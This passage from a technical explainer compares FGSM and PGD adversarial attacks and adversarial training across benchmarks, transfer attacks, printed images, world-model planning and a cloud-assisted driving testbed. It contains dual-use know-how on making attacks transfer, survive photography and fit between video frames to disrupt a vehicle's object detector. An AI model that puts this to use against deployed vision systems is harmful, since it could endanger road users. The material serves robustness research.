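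The best single-step methods came within 0.6 percentage points of PGD with weight averaging and took less than half the time. LIET was half a point behind and 2.7 times as fast. GradAlign's extra backpropagation used up most of the time that a single-step attack saves.

Pan and Yao say that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the single-step methods came close to PGD with weight averaging but didn't surpass it. They beat plain PGD by up to almost six points, but this is a poor comparison because they used weight averaging, which improved PGD by more than six points. Pan and Yao say that they applied averaging to every method, but they list PGD with averaging separately, so plain PGD seems not to have used it.

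Single-step training saves time but not memory. PGD also processes one step at a time and can discard the intermediate results before the next, so its peak memory is about the same as FGSM's. Methods that save a perturbation for each training image can need much more. The difference is clear on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images:

| Training method | CIFAR-100, under AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, under AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, minutes | Tiny ImageNet, peak memory |
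|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 26.90% | 19.77% | 476 | 4.56 GB |
| LIET | 26.64% | 19.88% | 191 | 4.61 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 26.29% | 19.55% | 187 | 18.57 GB |
| GradAlign | 25.37% | 17.87% | 599 | 6.76 GB |
| N-FGSM | 24.86% | 18.79% | 136 | 4.56 GB |
| NuAT | 14.41% | 10.20% | 255 | 6.58 GB |

LIET matched PGD with weight averaging on Tiny ImageNet and took 40% as long. GradAlign took longer than PGD and was less robust. NuAT, the best single-step method on CIFAR-10, was the worst of these six on both harder datasets, so a good result on one dataset doesn't guarantee one on another.

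Pan helped develop both LIET and the benchmark, so independent tests would be useful, although the code and settings are public. The benchmark also covers only everyday photographs at one budget. N-FGSM did reasonably well on all of the benchmark's three datasets but failed almost completely on PathMNIST in the SORA experiments.

### When one step is the better choice

Single-step training makes most sense for someone who needs to train many models, for example to compare architectures or settings, and can accept slightly lower robustness. The perturbation budget should be moderate, and the method should already have worked on similar data. On CIFAR-10, LIET can train two models in 87 minutes, while PGD with weight averaging needs 117 minutes for one.

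Single-step training saves no time if too many runs collapse. Without resets, Pan's method took about an hour per run and collapsed half the time, so getting one robust model would take about two hours on average. PGD training also took about two hours, with less risk of collapse. PGD is also the safer choice for large budgets, unfamiliar kinds of data and final models for which half a percentage point matters.

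Using two or three steps is a compromise that takes three or four gradient evaluations each time an image is used, instead of the eight for 7-step PGD. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which taking fewer but larger steps did not always change robustness much.

Every single-step training run needs a multi-step check, because accuracy on unchanged images and under FGSM can both rise during a collapse. Running 10-step PGD on 1,000 validation images after each epoch takes 10,000 gradient evaluations. An epoch of FGSM training on the other 49,000 images takes 98,000, so the check adds about 10%. A check with fewer steps can miss a collapse. In Pan's experiments, a collapsed model had 86% accuracy under 3-step PGD, but 10-step PGD defeated it.

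A collapse can go undetected even under PGD with 10 or 50 steps. One of Pan's failed runs had 59.2% accuracy under 10-step PGD on validation images. On test images, it had 25.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack.

The FastAT results for ELLE, the method that penalises departures from linearity, suggest a similar case. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.19% under 50-step PGD and 32.46% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25.27 points. Three runs could produce those AutoAttack figures if two scored about 47% and one scored about 3%. The 10-step check is therefore useful for stopping a bad run early, but the finished model still needs AutoAttack or a similarly strong test on images not used for training or choosing the checkpoint.

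## Other cases in which one step is enough

PGD's extra steps raise the loss on the model that supplies the gradients. They may add little when the adversarial example has to fool a different model, when it has to work after being printed and photographed, or when the first gradient already points to the right corner of the ℓ∞ ball. The evidence for FGSM is stronger in some of these cases than in others. Its best-known use is attacking models whose parameters the attacker can't access, but later multi-step methods outperform it there.

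### Attacks on a model the attacker cannot read

A transfer attack makes an adversarial example on one model, the source, and uses it against another, the target. It can work because models trained on the same task often have similar decision boundaries. The attacker needs neither the target's parameters nor its outputs on any test inputs.

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random initial weights, an Inception v3 with another activation function, and Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images with a budget of 16 pixel levels and reported two figures. The transfer rate covers only images on which the attack fooled the source, and is the share of these that the target also got wrong. The error rate covers all 1,000 images. The averages over the 12 pairs of different networks are:

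| Attack on the source | Transfer rate | Error rate on the target |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54% | 51% |
| Basic iterative method | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative least-likely-class attack | 12% | 31% |

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step methods are the best choice for black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't read the target's parameters. The error rates support this less strongly than the transfer rates do. FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method is 15 percentage points in transfer rate but only 5 in error rate. For attacks transferred from one ordinary copy of Inception v3 to the other, the two methods' error rates were 52% and 51%. The basic iterative method fools the source on more images, probably including harder ones, which lowers its transfer rate even if it fools the target just as often.

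The transfer rate matters to an attacker who can try many images on the source model and use only the successes. The error rate is more relevant to an attacker who has to use particular images. The error rate also includes images that the target model gets wrong without any attack, which is about 22% of images for Inception v3.

### Why more steps can transfer worse

Kurakin and colleagues suggested an explanation, which they did not test: iterative attacks overfit to the source's parameters. To illustrate, suppose the source has the two-input loss used earlier, L = δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − 1.5δ₁δ₂, and the target's loss is δ₁ + 0.2δ₂. Both losses have the same gradient at the original input, but only the source's loss is curved.

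| Attack on the source | Final point | Loss on the source | Loss on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (1, 1) | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| PGD | (1, −1) | 2.3 | 0.8 |

PGD's later steps follow a bend in the source model's loss that the target model's loss doesn't have, so they raise the source's loss but lower the target's. If the target's loss had the same bend, PGD would be the better attack on both models.

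The transfer results of Mądry and colleagues fit this account. They attacked their adversarially trained networks with examples from several sources, using 40-step PGD on MNIST and 7-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Dataset | Source of the examples | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Independently trained copy of the target | 96.8% | 96.0% |
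| MNIST | Different architecture (B) | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Independently trained copy of the target | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same architecture, ordinary training | 85.6% | 86.0% |

PGD was stronger when the source was a copy of the target, and FGSM was stronger when the architecture or the training differed. This would make sense if similar networks share some of their curvature. But there are only four comparisons, and one gap is just 0.4 points.

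FGSM may also gain some of its advantage in transfer by changing the image more. Kurakin and colleagues observed that it moves almost every input value by the full budget, whereas an iterative attack moves some values by less. They also found that attacks with larger budgets transfer better.

### Momentum and later transfer attacks

Momentum makes a multi-step attack transfer much better. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, described FGSM as underfitting the source and plain iteration as overfitting it. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of gradients:

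m_(t+1) = μ · m_t + ∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁

x_(t+1) = x_t + α · sign(m_(t+1)), with α = ε/K for K steps

The division gives every gradient the same total size, so no single step dominates the sum. μ sets how much the older gradients count, and with μ = 0 the attack is the plain iterative one. With momentum, one unusual gradient has less influence, so the attack keeps moving in directions that raise the loss along much of its path.

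Dong and colleagues made adversarial images on four source networks and tested each source's images on six targets. FGSM beat plain iteration in 22 of the 24 combinations, and MI-FGSM beat FGSM in all 24. When images made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, the success rates were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for plain iteration and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. Momentum did not weaken the attack on Inception v3 itself, where plain iteration and MI-FGSM both succeeded on every image and FGSM succeeded on 72.3%.

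A recent benchmark confirms this order. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a ResNet-50 with 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. They then tested the examples on seven other ordinary networks and five defences. VMI-FGSM in the table adds gradients from nearby points to MI-FGSM, and GRA is another multi-step attack. The success rates were:

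| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Vision transformer (ViT) | Average over the 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Plain iteration | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 65.4% |

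FGSM still transferred better than plain iteration to all 12 targets, consistent with the 2016 observation. However, the recommendation to use one step for black-box attacks doesn't hold, because MI-FGSM beat FGSM on 11 of the 12 targets and GRA's average success rate was more than twice FGSM's. FGSM beat MI-FGSM only on DiffPure, a defence that tries to remove the perturbation before classification.

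The better attacks need at least ten gradient evaluations per image, and VMI-FGSM needs more because it samples several points at each step. The extra computation rarely matters in a transfer attack, since the attacker can compute the examples in advance. One step is even less suitable when the attacker wants the target model to output a particular wrong class. Wang and colleagues allowed 300 iterations for such attacks.

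### Printed and photographed images

A perturbation that has to survive printing and photography can't rely on exact pixel values. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone, cropping the photos automatically and classifying them with Inception v3. They held the phone by hand, roughly facing the page, in ordinary indoor light, and didn't carefully control the angle or distance.

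Their main measure was the destruction rate, which is the share of the adversarial images that fooled the model in digital form that it classified correctly after they were photographed. They used 102 images for each combination of attack and budget. In one set of experiments they chose the images at random, and in the other they chose images that the attack had already made the model misclassify with at least 80% confidence.

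| Budget in pixel levels | FGSM, random images | Basic iterative, random images | FGSM, chosen images | Basic iterative, chosen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 49.5% | 80.8% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 32.4% | 77.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 14.6% | 64.7% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 5.1% | 60.0% |

FGSM examples survived more often in every row. The iterative least-likely-class attack did worst, with a destruction rate of 72.2% on random images at a budget of 16.

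A high survival rate doesn't always mean that more photographs fool the model, because the iterative attack starts with more successes. For random images at a budget of 16, the model's accuracy on the photographs was 36.4% under FGSM and 49.0% under the basic iterative method. At a budget of 4, the order reversed, with 52.9% under FGSM and 48.0% under the iterative method. Each test used about 100 images, so these figures have margins of error of around ten points. FGSM's advantage is much clearer for the chosen images, where accuracy at a budget of 16 was 5.1% under FGSM and 60.0% under the iterative method.

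When the images were chosen for confident wrong answers, the FGSM examples survived being photographed more often, while the iterative ones survived less often. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel values that photographing destroys. Tests with artificial changes to the images support this. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the examples from FGSM and the basic iterative method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, including up to 80% to 90% of examples from iterative attacks.

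None of these attacks took the camera into account. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) includes the physical distortion in the optimisation through a straight-through estimator, which uses the distortion in the forward pass and a simpler substitute in the backward pass, because the real process has no usable derivative. FGSM then reduced accuracy on printed images to zero at a budget of 16/255, while PGD did so at only 4/255. The test used six images, one of which the model misclassified without an attack, so it can't give precise success rates. But the result suggests that PGD did badly in 2016 because it optimised for the wrong conditions, not because it took many steps.

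Neither attack is likely to remain effective under large changes in viewpoint without further work. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) used the same destruction rate metric and found that changing the distance between camera and object severely disrupted most attacks. A moving vehicle changes that distance continuously, whereas a person photographing a page from directly in front does not.

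### Training world models for planning

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change after an action. A robot can use one to plan by starting with a random sequence of actions and adjusting it by gradient descent until the predicted result is close to the goal. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) found that such planning often settles on actions that work in the model but fail in the real environment. The search finds errors in the model much as an attack finds adversarial examples.

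Their remedy is a form of adversarial training that changes both the current state and the action, within fixed limits, to increase the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the true next state from the changed inputs. It uses FGSM with a random start and a step of 1.25ε, the same design that Wong and colleagues used for classifiers. Agrawal and colleagues compared this with short PGD runs on two navigation tasks, moving a ball through a maze (PointMaze) and passing through a door between two rooms (Wall).

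| Training attack | Backward passes per update | PointMaze, minutes per epoch | PointMaze, planning success | Wall, minutes per epoch | Wall, planning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 120 | 94% | 14 | 94% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 165 | 96% | 20 | 90% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 4 | 201 | 94% | 24 | 94% |

Three steps took about 70% longer than one and gave the same success rates. Without adversarial training, the success rates in the main experiments were 68% on PointMaze and 80% on Wall, so one step achieved most of the possible improvement.

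The comparison is too small to detect minor differences. The main experiments used 50 trajectories for each task, and if the comparison did too, a difference of two percentage points is a single trajectory. The comparison also doesn't include the longer PGD runs that are common in adversarial training for classifiers.

One step may be enough here because Agrawal and colleagues want a loss that is smooth enough for a planner to follow. They measure success by whether the plan works, and they don't claim that the model withstands the worst perturbation within the limits. Training is also short, at one epoch for PointMaze and two for Wall, which leaves little time for catastrophic overfitting.

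Their algorithm also reuses perturbations. It draws random noise at the start of a trajectory, takes one gradient step for the first state, and uses the resulting perturbation as the starting point for the next state. Consecutive states are often similar, so this reuse may provide some of the benefit of extra steps.

### When the input does not wait

An attacker who changes live video has to compute each perturbation before the next frame arrives. FGSM has an advantage if there is time for only one gradient evaluation, but experiments rarely measure whether time is that short.

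A driving testbed comes close to this situation. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small robot vehicle that sends camera frames to a server, which detects objects and returns driving commands. They attacked the object detector with FGSM and 10-step PGD, changing each frame before detection. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. With a budget of 0.04 of the pixel range, the results were:

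| Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.22 | 0.15 |

PGD was much stronger, especially at making the detector miss objects. Al Islam and El-Wakeel don't report how long either attack took, so their results don't show that PGD would have been too slow.

In their network tests, delays of 150 to 250 milliseconds corresponded to a loss of three to four frames, so an attack has roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds before the next frame arrives. If a gradient evaluation took 20 milliseconds, FGSM would finish in time, while ten steps of PGD would take 200 milliseconds. The vehicle already failed to stop at stop signs when the network added a delay of 150 milliseconds, so the delay from ten steps could disrupt the driving even if the image were unchanged.

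Even then, the attack could take two steps, which would need 40 milliseconds and still fit between frames. It could also start from the previous frame's perturbation, since neighbouring frames often look alike. A time limit is therefore a reason to use as many steps as fit, and FGSM is the right choice only if just one step fits.

### Small budgets and nearly linear models

FGSM and PGD should give similar results when the perturbation budget ε is small. The error from curvature scales with ε², while the increase in loss that FGSM expects scales with ε, so halving the budget roughly halves the error relative to that increase.

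FGSM can even be exact on a curved loss. If no gradient entry changes sign anywhere in the ℓ∞ ball, moving each value in the direction of its sign always raises the loss, so the corner that FGSM chooses is the maximum. In the two-input example, the entry for δ₂ is 0.2 − 1.5δ₁, which stays positive as long as δ₁ is below 0.133. The outcome therefore depends on the budget:

| Budget | Loss at FGSM's corner, (ε, ε) | Loss at (ε, −ε) |
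|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.220 |
| 1 | −0.300 | 2.300 |

With a budget of 0.1, PGD can't improve on FGSM, however many steps it takes. In a real network with thousands of input values, some gradient entries will be close to zero and change sign almost immediately. These entries contribute little to the loss, so the two attacks can still give nearly the same result.

The gap between one-step and iterative attacks narrowed at a smaller budget when Kurakin and colleagues ran least-likely-class attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network. Accuracy was 28.8 percentage points higher under the one-step attack than under the iterative one at a budget of 16 pixel levels, and still 7.5 points higher at a budget of 2.

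The gap can be small at larger budgets if the model is close to linear. In the FGSM training run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured, accuracies under the two attacks differed by only 3.4 percentage points just before the model collapsed. Near-linearity may not hold once the weights change, so anyone who relies on it should compare the two attacks on a sample of images each time the model changes.

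### Quick screening

One adversarial example is enough to show that a network isn't robust on an image, so FGSM can quickly refute a claim of robustness. Mądry and colleagues report that FGSM cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% with one gradient evaluation per image, which is enough to conclude that the network isn't robust without trying a stronger attack.

FGSM can also serve as a first pass before PGD, but the saving depends on when PGD stops. FGSM cut the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues from 87.3% to 56.1%. On 10,000 test images, it would therefore need one gradient evaluation for each of the 8,730 correctly classified images and would remove 3,120 of them from the PGD test. If PGD always runs for 20 steps, removing those images avoids 62,400 evaluations, a net saving of 53,670. If PGD stops at its first success and takes about three steps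 on these easy images, removing them avoids only about 9,360 evaluations, a net saving of about 630.

FGSM is more useful as a regression test, which developers run after every change to a model or its code to catch unexpected effects. On 1,000 fixed images, FGSM takes 1,000 gradient evaluations, compared with up to 20,000 for 20-step PGD. The test should flag a large change in FGSM accuracy in either direction. A sharp fall means the model has become easier to attack in at least one way. A sharp rise is also a reason to run PGD, because it can be a sign of catastrophic overfitting or label leaking.

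Passing an FGSM test is not evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence that researchers had tested only with FGSM, reporting 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 of the pixel range. That budget is large enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, so the true accuracy could be no higher than the share of images in the most common class.
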